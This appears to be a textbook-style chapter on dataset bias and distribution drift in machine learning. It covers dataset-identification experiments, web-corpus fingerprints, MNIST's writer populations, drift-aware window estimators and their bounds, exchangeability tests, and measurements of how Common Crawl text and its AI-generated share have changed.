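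If the classifier is wrong on 8% of the images, a developer who ignores the clustering will report a margin of about 0.17 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 1.7 points. Collecting ten times as many images from the same hospitals would increase the effective number only from 990 to just under 1,000, because the first term doesn't depend on $m$. Taking 500 images from each of 200 hospitals would nearly double the effective number without requiring more images.

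The calculation depends on the target distribution. A developer who plans to use the classifier only at these 100 hospitals, in the same proportions, doesn't need to account for which hospitals are in the sample. Only the second term remains, and the 100,000 images are equivalent to about 111,000 independent ones. To estimate performance at a new hospital, the developer has to hold out entire hospitals instead of splitting the images at random.

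### Name That Dataset

Once we know where the examples came from, we can test whether the sources differ. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested this with a game called Name That Dataset, in which a program guesses which dataset a single image came from. If two datasets were samples from the same distribution, no program could do better than chance.

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve popular datasets. It identified the right dataset 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of this was expected, since a few of the datasets focused on landscapes and others on single objects. But when they cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier still chose correctly among five datasets 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset had a disproportionate share of cars seen from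 the side, and another had a disproportionate share of racing cars.

The differences affected performance too. Programs trained to recognize images containing cars averaged 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. However, some datasets are easier than others. A program trained to recognize people in ImageNet images scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% elsewhere, mainly because two of the other datasets were so easy. A change in score between datasets therefore reflects both how different they are and how hard they are.

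Later datasets were much larger, and their makers tried to make them more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) played the game with three of them: YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned images from across the internet. Their network named the correct dataset for 84.7% of images it had not seen, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%, while twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4%. The larger network's lowest score on any combination of three datasets was 62.8%, on a combination that included DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

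Liu and He also ran a control experiment. They drew three sets of images at random from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart. With up to 10,000 images in each set, the network memorized the training images and classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy on new images from the same three sets was about 33%. The high scores on the real datasets therefore can't be due to memorization.

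There is a simple connection between this game and the total variation distance. If an example comes from one of two distributions with equal probability, the best possible guesser is right with probability

$$\frac{1+\text{total variation distance}}{2}$$

Any classifier's accuracy on new examples therefore gives a lower limit on the distance, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 75% means the distance is at least 0.5. We can't get this limit by measuring the distance between the empirical distributions, because that distance is always 1 when the two collections have no photograph in common, even if they came from the same source. A classifier that does no better than chance doesn't show that the distance is small, because it may just be a poor classifier.

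### Content or resolution?

The accuracy doesn't show what the difference consists of. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed most of the information from images in the same three datasets and trained new classifiers on what was left. With the full images, their classifier was right 82.0% of the time. With only the outlines of objects it scored 73.2%, with a map of which objects were where 69.8%, and with a one-sentence caption written by a language model 63.8%. With nothing but the average color of each image, it still scored 48.5%. (Flickr photographs tend to be darker.)

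Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that most of the accuracy has little to do with content. The datasets contain images of different sizes, and shrinking or enlarging them to a standard size leaves faint traces. They generated meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. Three classifiers trained on the real images assigned between 75% and 83% of these textures to DataComp. Shrinking all the real images and then enlarging them again, which blurs the traces, lowered the accuracy from around 85% to around 70%.

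Saleknia and Sabokrou instead used features from an existing vision model to sort the images into three clusters by content, then checked how well the clusters matched the datasets. The match was 46.95%, not far above chance, and they concluded that earlier work had greatly exaggerated the differences in content.

The texture experiment is convincing evidence that the classifiers use resolution. The clustering result is weaker evidence that content hardly differs, because clustering groups images by whatever varies most. It might separate people from landscapes in every dataset, and the clusters would then match the datasets poorly even if one dataset had twice as many landscapes as another. Captions also contain no trace of resizing, unless blurriness affects what the captioning model writes, yet a classifier using only captions reached 63.8% accuracy. Both papers describe the content similarly,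 with outdoor scenes in YFCC and products and graphics in DataComp.

A difference in resolution is a difference in distribution, but whether it matters depends on how the data is used. The output of a model that recognizes dogs shouldn't depend on resolution, but a model trained on the pooled images could learn to associate low resolution with whatever the DataComp images show.

### Same web, different filters

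The image datasets came from different places, so it isn't very surprising that they differ. Text datasets for language models are a stricter test because many of them start from the same archive, Common Crawl. Their makers extract the text from web pages, remove duplicates and filter out pages that look like junk.

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to identify which of these datasets a single text came from. For C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, which went through similar processing, the model was right 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When choosing between only C4 and FineWeb, it was right 88% of the time, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.76. Two machine learning researchers who studied samples of both datasets and then classified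 100 texts averaged 63% accuracy.

Formatting accounted for a large part of the difference. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, bullet points and similar marks, accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell from about 87% to 72%. Word counts alone gave 63%. When another language model lightly rewrote all the texts, accuracy fell only to 83%, but it fell to 66% when the instructions also discouraged formatting.

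They then trained a separate language model on each dataset and tested it on all of them. Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is still undecided at each step, so lower is better. These are the results for five of the seven datasets, and for a model trained on an equal mixture of all seven:

| Tested on | Trained on C4 | FineWeb | RefinedWeb | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Mixture |
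|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 46.1 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 46.2 | 51.9 | 37.4 |
| DCLM | 54.8 | 53.1 | 45.4 | 32.3 | 57.2 | 33.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 31.4 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 26.4 |

Perplexities are best compared within a row, since some datasets are easier to predict than others. In every row, the model trained on that row's dataset did best and the model trained on the mixture came second, although it had seen only a seventh as much text from that dataset. The mixture model did best on two outside benchmarks. The increase in perplexity from training on a different dataset varied widely. On C4, the FineWeb model's perplexity was 12% higher than the C4 model's, but on DCLM, the C4 model's was 70% higher than the DCLM model's. DCLM's text extraction tool often puts blank lines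 between sentences, which may explain some of this difference.

C4 comes from a single month of web crawling in 2019, while FineWeb covers many years, so dates may contribute to the difference between them. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that text from different years within one corpus can differ as much as text from two corpora. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make a cleaner comparison because FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb left after filtering pages for educational value, so the crawls and text extraction are the same. Yet on FineWeb text, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 45.1, compared with 34.4 for the model trained on FineWeb.

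Filtering alone is therefore enough to create a different distribution. If a filter keeps one page in ten, every page in the filtered collection passes the filter, but only 10% of pages in the original do, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.9. Two teams that filter the same archive but disagree about which tenth to keep could end up with datasets that hardly overlap.

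### Census employees and high-school students

People also differ as sources, even when they all do the same simple task. In the early 1990s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected handwriting samples to compare programs for reading census forms. The training digits came from Census Bureau employees. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) recounts that NIST deliberately chose a new population for the test, 500 high-school students in Maryland. The students' digits proved much harder for the 46 classifiers, which 26 organizations had entered. According to Thomas and colleagues, programs with error rates below 1% on held-out digits from the employees did substantially worse on the students' digits.

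LeCun, Cortes and Burges write in *The MNIST Database* that they mixed the two groups so that results wouldn't depend on which part of the data served as the training set. Employees wrote half of the 60,000 training digits and half of the 10,000 test digits, and students wrote the rest. They also made sure that nobody's handwriting was in both the training and test sets. The result, MNIST (the M stands for "modified"), became one of the most widely used datasets in machine learning.

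Mixing made the training and test sets alike, but the students' digits were still less neat than the employees'. An error rate on MNIST is an average over the two populations, each weighted one-half, and nobody chose those weights to match any actual set of forms. If a program misread 0.2% of the employees' digits and 1.4% of the students', its MNIST error rate would be 0.8%. If students had filled in only a tenth of the forms, its error rate would be about 0.3%.

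The record of who wrote which MNIST digits was nearly lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) matched the MNIST images to the original NIST files and found that the first 5,001 test digits seem to come from students and the other 4,999 from employees. The MNIST web page gives the opposite order and describes the first 5,000 as cleaner and easier. Anyone who used that page to compare the two groups of writers would have mistaken each group for the other.

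Yadav and Bottou also found that just 48 employees wrote those 4,999 digits, about 104 each. If errors on digits by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be about 11, and the digits would measure the error rate about as precisely as roughly 440 independent ones. They note that having so few writers might raise concerns about statistical significance, but that these clean digits contribute little to the total error.

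The original MNIST test set had 60,000 digits, of which its makers released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000 and tested a standard network on both parts. It misclassified 0.82% of the official digits and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones. Researchers spent twenty-five years publishing whatever did well on the official digits, so they may have adapted their methods to them. But almost all the employees' digits in the reconstructed part come from employees who wrote none of the official ones, so the difference could also be partly due to the writers. The usual margin of error, 0.2 percentage points for the official test set, is calculated as if all 10,000 digits were independent, although at most 298 people wrote them.

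### Hospitals, camera traps and continents

In 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, a benchmark made up of datasets in which each example has a label for its source. The test examples come from sources that are missing from the training set or rare in it.

One of the datasets contains small images of lymph node tissue, some with tumors, from five hospitals. A standard network trained on images from three of the hospitals correctly classified about 93% of new images from those three, but only about 70% of images from a separate test hospital. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, and a network can come to depend on the resulting colors. Because there was just one test hospital, the result shows that a large drop can happen but gives little idea of how large a typical drop would be.

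WILDS also includes photographs from more than 300 camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. The background is the same every day at each camera, and some species live near only a few of the cameras. A standard network scored about 47 out of 100 on photographs from the cameras it had trained on and 31 on those from new cameras, with every species weighted equally. In a third dataset, the task is to identify the use of a building or piece of land from a satellite image. The network classified about 53% of the test images correctly overall, but only about 32% of those from Africa. The test images were also more recent than the training images, so these figures combine the effects of place and time.

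These results are for the networks of 2021, and later ones may do better, but the sources still differ. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite work in which a classifier identified the dataset that a brain scan came from with 71.5% accuracy. Adjusting the scans to remove differences between sites made the dataset harder to identify while preserving biological variation. They also note that models trained at one hospital often fail at another because equipment, procedures and patients differ.

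Adjusting the scans can remove differences caused by equipment, but it should preserve those caused by patients' health. If one hospital specializes in advanced cases, its scans look different because its patients are sicker, and making them indistinguishable from another hospital's would erase signs of disease. The label "hospital" covers both kinds of difference, and separating them requires more information, such as the scanner model and the reason for each referral.

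### Weights that developers choose

Developers of a language model can divide the text they collect into domains, usually by source, and choose a weight for each instead of keeping the proportions in which the text exists. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* describes several ways of doing this.

A common default is to make each weight proportional to the amount of text in the domain. Another is to give every domain the same weight. Developers of multilingual models often choose something in between, by raising each domain's natural share $p_i$ to a power and rescaling to get its weight $k_i$:

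$$k_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The number $T$ is called the temperature. At $T=1$ the weights are proportional, and as $T$ grows they approach equality. Suppose three languages make up 90%, 9% and 1% of a collection. At a temperature of 1.43, the value used for the model mBERT, their weights would be about 80%, 16% and 3.5%. At 3.33, the value used for XLM-R, they would be about 57%, 28% and 15%. The smallest language's share would then be fifteen times its natural size, and the model could memorize the language's few documents because they repeat so often. The UniMax method therefore limits how many times any domain may repeat.

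Some developers choose the weights by experiment. Training a full-sized model on every candidate mixture would take too much compute, so they train much smaller models, find the weights that work best for those, and use the same weights for the large model. This assumes that weights that work well for a small model also work well for a large one. The result also depends on the held-out text used to compare the mixtures, which takes the place of the target distribution. If that text is mostly encyclopedia articles, the procedure will tend to favor sources that improve performance on encyclopedia articles.

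Developers often keep their mixture weights secret, but researchers can estimate them from a model's output. Mansour and Heckel took two models with published mixtures, prompted each with single random tokens, and used a classifier to sort the resulting texts by source. The shares were close to the true weights for most sources. The main errors were between C4 and general Common Crawl text, which is unsurprising because C4 is part of Common Crawl.

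It is much harder to tell which of two mixtures a single text came from if both mixtures use the same sources. Suppose one dataset is 60% news and 40% fiction, and another is 40% news and 60% fiction. Even a classifier that never confuses news with fiction could name the right dataset only 60% of the time, because the total variation distance between the two is just 0.2. With a few hundred texts from one of the datasets, though, counting the news articles would be enough to tell which dataset they came from.

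The weights can also change during training. For mmBERT, a multilingual model, the temperature rose from 1.43 to 2 and then to 3.33. In the three-language example, the smallest language's weight would rise from 3.5% to 7% and then to 15%. Even if the text in each language came from a stationary source, the examples would not be exchangeable, because their order would depend on the schedule.

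## What can be learned from a source that changes?

The developers of mmBERT know which mixture of languages they used at each stage of training, because they chose it. Most sources change without anyone choosing or recording how. To allow for this, suppose that the examples are still independent but that each one comes from its own distribution, from $P_1$ for the oldest to $P_n$ for the latest. As the dataset grows, the empirical distribution then approaches the average of all these distributions:

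$$\bar{P}_n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i$$

An average over time may not describe the source at any moment. Suppose a corpus has the same number of documents from 2015 and 2025, and a word appears in 10% of the 2015 documents and 50% of the 2025 documents. The pooled rate is 30%, which is wrong for both years.

If the rate had risen steadily and the corpus covered the whole period evenly, 30% would at least be right for 2020. But averaging can also create patterns that never existed. If a second word had the same history, and the two words appeared independently of each other within each year, both would appear in 1% of the 2015 documents and 25% of the 2025 documents. In the two-year corpus, that averages to 13%. If the words were also independent in the pooled corpus, they would appear together in only 9% of documents. The pooled corpus therefore shows an association that is absent from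 both years. With a steady rise, they would appear together in 10.3% of documents, which is still more than 9%.

We could not tell from the precision of the pooled frequencies that the source had changed. For a list of $k$ possible outcomes, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, prove that the expected total variation distance between the empirical distribution and the average distribution is at most $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{k/n}$, even if every example has a different distribution. Changes in the source can even make the frequencies vary less. In 100 documents, 50 from each year, the number containing the word has a standard deviation of 4.1, compared with 4.6 for 100 documents from a stationary source with a rate of 30%.

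### How far back to look

Someone who wants to know the present distribution, $P_n$, can ignore the oldest examples and use only the latest $r$, called a window. Let $\hat{P}^r$ be the empirical distribution of the window and $P^r$ the average of the $r$ distributions behind it. Since the direct distance between two distributions can't exceed the distance by way of a third,

$$\text{TV}(P_n,\hat{P}^r)\;\le\;\underbrace{\text{TV}(P^r,\hat{P}^r)}_{\text{statistical error}}+\underbrace{\text{TV}(P_n,P^r)}_{\text{drift error}}$$

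where TV is the total variation distance. A longer window reduces the statistical error, which is of order $\sqrt{k/r}$, but it may increase the drift error by including examples from a time when the source was different.

To find the best window, we need some limit on the drift. The most common assumption, which Peter Bartlett introduced in 1992, is that the distribution moves by at most a fixed distance $D$ from one example to the next. The oldest distribution in the window is then less than $rD$ away from the present one, so with all constants set to 1, the error is at most

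$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{r}}+rD$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives the best window and the lowest bound:

$$r=\left(\frac{k}{4D^2}\right)^{1/3},\qquad \text{error bound}=3\left(\frac{kD}{4}\right)^{1/3}$$

The window is therefore of order $(k/D^2)^{1/3}$ and the error bound of order $(kD)^{1/3}$. Take ten possible outcomes and a drift of at most 0.00001 per example, slow enough that a complete change would take at least 100,000 examples:

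| Latest examples used | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.317 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 50,000 | 0.014 | 0.500 | 0.514 |

The best window contains about 2,900 examples and gives an error bound of about 0.09, which a billion older examples wouldn't improve. (Keeping track of the constants halves both kinds of error, which lowers the bound to 0.044 but leaves the best window unchanged.) If the data were i.i.d., the only error would be statistical, and it would halve each time the dataset quadrupled, falling toward zero. With drift, halving the bound requires a source that changes eight times more slowly and a window four times as long.

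The bound also gets worse as the number of possible outcomes increases. With 50,000 equally common words and the same drift, the best window has 50,000 examples and the bound is 1.5, which is useless because the distance can't exceed 1.

Bartlett's assumption can be far too pessimistic, because it allows every change to push the distribution further in the same direction. Suppose 99% of a shop's sales follow a fixed pattern and the other 1% go to a special offer that changes with every sale. Any two distributions in the shop's history are at most 0.01 apart, but under Bartlett's assumption, which limits only the change between consecutive distributions, the distribution could change completely within a hundred sales. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example of this kind, in which the error can fall to order $D$ instead of $(kD)^{1/3}$ if we know that the drift doesn't accumulate.

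Many sources probably fall between these extremes. If a source drifts at random, its steps partly cancel, and its typical distance from where it started grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the drift error in the example with ten outcomes were $\sqrt{r}\,D$ instead of $rD$, the best window would have about 316,000 examples and the error bound would be about 0.011. So the assumed pattern of drift can matter as much as its assumed speed.

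### Choosing a window without measuring the drift

We can't calculate the best window without knowing the drift, and we can't measure the drift directly if we have only one example from each distribution. A six followed by a two could come from one die or from two dice with very different odds. If we have many examples from each moment, as with large collections of web pages from different months, we can compare the moments. But even then, we can't observe changes after the last collection.

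Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, found a way to choose a window without estimating the drift. Their algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. At each step, it compares the empirical distributions of the latest $r$ and the latest $2r$ examples. If sampling error could plausibly explain the difference, it accepts the longer window and continues. Otherwise, the source must have changed noticeably within those $2r$ examples, so the algorithm stops and returns $r$.

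The comparison works because both windows contain many examples, even though each distribution contributed only one. If the windows nearly agree, doubling can't have added much drift error, and the drop in statistical error makes up for it. If they clearly disagree, every window of $2r$ or more includes a substantial change. The algorithm's error is at most a constant factor larger than the best achievable balance of the two errors, apart from a small extra term for checking several windows. If the source is stationary, the algorithm will probably keep doubling until it uses at least half of the data, so its error still falls to zero as the dataset grows.

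For example, suppose a word's rate jumped from 10% to 50% exactly 4,096 documents ago. To simplify the stopping rule, suppose the algorithm stops when the rates in the two windows differ by more than $4/\sqrt{r}$. The rate is about 50% in every window of up to 4,096 documents, but about 30% in the latest 8,192. This difference of 20 percentage points exceeds the limit of 6.25, so the algorithm stops and correctly reports a rate of about 50%.

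Suppose instead that the same jump happened only 50 documents ago. The latest 64 documents would show about 41% and the latest 128 about 26%, but for windows this small the rule allows a difference of 50 points. Each further doubling halves the difference but reduces the allowance by only about 30%, so the algorithm never stops. With a million documents, it would report a rate of about 10%. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the proof multiplies the statistical error by a constant factor of 21. A rule with a smaller allowance would detect more recent changes, but it would also stop more often because of chance fluctuations.

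The algorithm also has to know how quickly the statistical error falls, which for a list of outcomes means knowing the number of outcomes, $k$. This is difficult for an online shop that keeps adding and removing products. Mazzetto later removed this requirement by estimating the statistical error from the data, using the bound by Cohen and colleagues that doesn't require knowing $k$. The list of outcomes can then be infinite and can change over time.

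### No method can do much better

A cleverer method might seem able to get below the error of order $(kD)^{1/3}$, perhaps by making better use of the old examples. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that none can in the worst case, except by a constant factor. Let $\Delta_r$ be the largest distance that the drift assumption allows between the present distribution and any of the latest $r$, and let $r^*$ be the longest window for which $\Delta_r\le\sqrt{k/r}$. For every method, there is then a source that satisfies the assumption and gives the method an expected error of at least order

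$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{r^*}}$$

The theorem assumes independent examples, $k$ possible outcomes and an $r^*$ larger than $k$. It also requires the limit on the drift to grow without abrupt jumps as we look further back. Under Bartlett's assumption and with enough examples, the error is again of order $(kD)^{1/3}$.

The proof constructs a family of sources that are hard to tell apart. With ten outcomes, for example, all are equally likely at first, and they form five pairs. At a certain point, each pair either stays as it is or begins to shift probability slowly from one member to the other, so there are $2^5=32$ possible sources. Examples from before that point don't help to tell the sources apart, because all 32 were identical then. The later examples are too few to show reliably which pairs have shifted, but the shifts are by then large enough that a wrong guess causes a large error. Shifts that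 started earlier would be larger but easier to detect, so the proof uses the starting point that makes the problem hardest.

Mazzetto and Upfal also consider someone who has to estimate the current distribution after every example. They show that if $D$ is less than $1/k$, a source can keep that person's average error at order $(kD)^{1/3}$ forever.

These are worst cases, and someone who knows more about the source may do better. For instance, if a source always drifts in the same direction, a method can extrapolate instead of averaging recent data. But this requires a reason to expect the drift to continue in that direction, and the drift limit alone doesn't provide one.

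It is also possible to improve the constant factor. A window gives its oldest example full weight and the one before that no weight at all, which seems crude. Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, studied weights that decline with age, measuring drift by the Wasserstein distance. Unequal weights $w_i$ reduce the effective number of examples to

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

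A window of 3,000 examples has an effective number of 3,000 and an average age of about 1,500 steps. If the weights instead decline in a straight line to zero over the latest 4,000 examples, the effective number is still 3,000, but the weighted average age is only about 1,330 steps. The statistical error is therefore similar and the drift error is smaller. Weights that shrink by a fixed percentage with each step back, a popular alternative, don't have this advantage over a window, because at the same effective number the weighted average age is also about 1,500 steps.

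Keehan and colleagues prove that if the drift limit grows steadily with age, the best straight-line weights are at least as good by their criterion as the best window or the best percentage decline. The proof covers the most common versions of the Wasserstein distance. But the remaining error still depends on the cube root of the drift over a wide range. *Nonstationary Distribution Estimation via Wasserstein Probability Flows* (2025) instead penalizes large changes between the estimates for consecutive periods. Its method also never gives an older observation more weight than a newer one.

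No choice of weights can reveal a change that has only just happened. Keehan and colleagues give the extreme case of a source that has always produced the same value and is about to produce a different one. Every weighted average of its past values equals the old value.

### What shuffling erases

All these methods require knowing the order of the examples. Developers often shuffle a dataset before training on it or splitting it, and if they don't keep the dates, they lose the most direct evidence of drift.

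*Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) shows how much evidence the order of the data can contain. It uses an imaginary betting game to test whether 9,298 handwritten digits, collected by the US Postal Service from zip codes, were exchangeable. A program calculates how strange each new digit is by comparing its distance to the nearest earlier digit with the same label and its distance to the nearest one with a different label. It then ranks that strangeness among all the digits so far. If the digits are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so no betting strategy makes money on average by predicting the ranks. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and can't go into debt then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units.

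One betting strategy turned 1 unit into 20 billion with the digits in their original order. If the digits were exchangeable, the chance of ever reaching that much would be at most one in 20 billion. When Fedorova and colleagues shuffled the digits, which left the empirical distribution unchanged, the strategy ended with about 0.01 units.

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes that shuffling a dataset, like shuffling a deck of cards, makes it exchangeable but not i.i.d. Shuffling can also make a test on held-out examples misleading. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) uses the same postal digits to test a method that should make mistakes 5% of the time if the data are exchangeable. The error rate was about 5% on the shuffled digits but higher in the original order, especially on the last 2,007 digits, which are the dataset's official test set. Someone who tested the method only on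 shuffled digits would have missed the higher error rate.

The same thing would happen with the word whose rate rose from 10% to 50%. On a random held-out part of the two-year corpus, a model that always predicts a 30% chance of the word would have an average squared error of 0.21, the lowest possible for a constant prediction. On new documents from 2025, its error would be 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a model that always predicts 50%. Holding out the latest documents instead of a random selection would have revealed the higher error.

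Even when the data are in their original order, failing to find drift is weak evidence that there is none. Fedorova and colleagues also tested a set of satellite images. The earlier betting strategies were inadequate for these images, so they needed a more flexible one that learned what to bet on from the previous ranks.

### Trend or cycle?

We can know that a source has changed without knowing how it will change next. Suppose the word's rate rose from 10% in 2015 to 50% in 2025, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. This could be a permanent change that is now complete, or the first half of a twenty-year cycle. Both explanations can fit the record equally well, but the rate in 2035 would be 50% under the first and 10% under the second. Collecting more documents from the same ten years would only measure the same curve more precisely.

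Economists have the same problem, even with much longer records. Müller and Watson (2015), in *Low-Frequency Econometrics*, note that time series of typical length contain limited information about long-run variation. Seventy years of quarterly figures contain 280 numbers but fewer than three separate 25-year periods, so for questions about what happens over 25 years, the sample size is closer to three than to 280.

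A stationary source can produce what looks like a trend. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, simulated series with no trend but with long-term persistence, meaning that a high value makes high values somewhat more likely for a very long time afterwards. They applied the standard test for a linear trend, which should give a false alarm in 5% of trendless series. At a level of persistence within the range that others have estimated for many natural records, such as river flows, the test gave a false alarm about half the time. Longer series didn't help much, as the results were similar for 100 and 2,000 observations.

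The standard test fails because it assumes deviations from the trend are independent. Cohn and Lins built a test that allows for persistence, and its false alarm rate was close to 5%. But an analyst must first decide whether to allow for persistence, and a short record provides little evidence for making that decision.

A changing source can also be mistaken for a stationary one. Adding a random walk with very small steps to a stationary series makes it nonstationary, because the sum will eventually wander arbitrarily far. But for a record of any given length, the steps can be too small for any test to detect. So we can sometimes show that data are not exchangeable, as with the postal digits, but we can't establish from a finite record that a source is stationary.

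### Predicting without a fixed distribution

Some guarantees don't require a distribution. As Fedorova and colleagues mention, prediction with expert advice is a branch of machine learning that makes no statistical assumptions about the data. In each round, a learner receives the predictions of $N$ forecasters, makes its own prediction and then sees the outcome. Its regret is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any single forecaster.

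A standard method is to predict a weighted average of the forecasts. All the forecasters start with the same weight, and after each round the learner reduces each one's weight according to its loss, by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the loss grows. If the losses are between 0 and 1 and the loss function is convex (as squared error is), then with a suitable rate of reduction, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most

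$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

With ten forecasters and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. It holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent chooses to make the learner fail. The regret per round falls to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The regret bound guarantees only that the learner's error will be close to the best single forecaster's, and on a changing source, every forecaster may be bad. Suppose the learner reads the 2015 documents and then the 2025 documents, with one forecaster who always predicts a 10% chance of the word and another who always predicts 50%. Both have an average squared error of 0.25. Switching from the first forecaster to the second when the 2025 documents began would have reduced the average to 0.17, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the learner will match that.

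Other bounds compare the learner with the best decision in each round, but they too depend on how much the source changes. Keehan and colleagues describe a result by Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi for a learner who gets only noisy feedback about the loss from its decisions. If the loss function changes by a total of at most $V$ over $T$ rounds, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for a broad class of problems. The learner can achieve this by restarting from scratch every $(T/V)^{2/3}$ rounds.

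If $V$ stays fixed while the number of rounds $T$ grows, the regret per round falls to zero. But if the costs change by $\rho$ every round, then $V$ is about $\rho T$ and the regret per round stays at order $\rho^{1/3}$. The learner should then restart about every $\rho^{-2/3}$ rounds. The best window for estimating a distribution depends on the drift in the same way.

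## How much does web text change over time?

How far back a learner's training data should go depends on how fast its source changes. Researchers can use Common Crawl to measure how fast web text changes. It has published a snapshot of billions of pages, called a crawl, roughly every month for more than a decade.

Two crawls can differ because the world changed, for example because people started writing about new software. They can also differ because the collection changed, for example because the crawler began to visit other sites or a dataset's makers altered their filters. A third cause is that language models have written or edited a growing share of the web since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Knowing the cause helps in deciding whether to retrain a model. New software may be a reason to retrain, but a crawler finding more online shops may not be.

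The date of a crawl is also a poor guide to when people wrote its pages. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 30–40% of the web addresses in the crawls it used had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest were revisits to pages that may not have changed. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only about 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl have a publication date in their code. "Text from 2024" therefore usually means text that Common Crawl collected in 2024, even if someone wrote it in 2010.

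### Twelve years of crawls

Thomas and colleagues compared text from different years within three corpora used to train language models. All three use web crawls starting in 2013 but filter them differently. DCLM-Baseline runs to 2022, Nemotron-CC to 2024 and FineWeb-Edu to 2025. In each corpus, the median document grew longer over the years, and the text became easier to compress, which means it followed more predictable patterns.

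The mix of subjects and the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech also moved away from their 2013 values almost every year. So did the average embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Within a single corpus, the average embedding moved about as far over the decade as DCLM-Baseline was from Nemotron-CC in 2013. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline were twice that far apart, so a different filter can change the text more than a decade did.

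These distances mostly grew, whereas they would have gone up and down if web text had only fluctuated around a fixed average. The changes therefore accumulated, as in Bartlett's assumption from the previous section.

The sharpest yearly change in subject matter came in 2017 in all three corpora, probably mainly because Common Crawl had just widened its coverage by adding pages within two links of a million popular sites. The number of different hosts (roughly, websites) doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), which built another corpus from the same crawls, found that the shares of Wikipedia and news pages dropped sharply in 2017. Someone who didn't know about the wider crawling might take the drop in news pages as a sign that people had become less interested in the news.

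Filtering is a less likely explanation for the longer trends, because the average quality scores that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline use for filtering hardly changed over the years. But subtler changes in crawling could have contributed, and the measurements don't separate their effects from those of changes in the world.

### Pages that models wrote

Thomas and colleagues also ran an AI text detector on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The estimated probability that text was AI-generated was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of four expressions associated with AI text, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". The other trends began years earlier, so language models can't have started them, though they may have sped them up.

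To find out how much of the web now contains such text, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They couldn't simply count the pages that a detector flagged, because detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. With a single detector, the share of flagged pages $q$ is related to the true share of AI pages $\theta$ by

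$$q=\theta s+(1-\theta)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

where $s$ is the probability that the detector flags an AI page and $f$ is the probability that it flags a human one. For example, if $s$ is 72% and $f$ is 4.5%, which are close to the error rates of their main detector on English text, then a detector that flags 27% of pages implies a true share of 33%.

Visokay and colleagues estimated $f$ from crawls before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web. Their full method combines two detectors and allows for different error rates on different kinds of pages. They estimate that by August 2026, about 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained some text that AI had generated or edited. This share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

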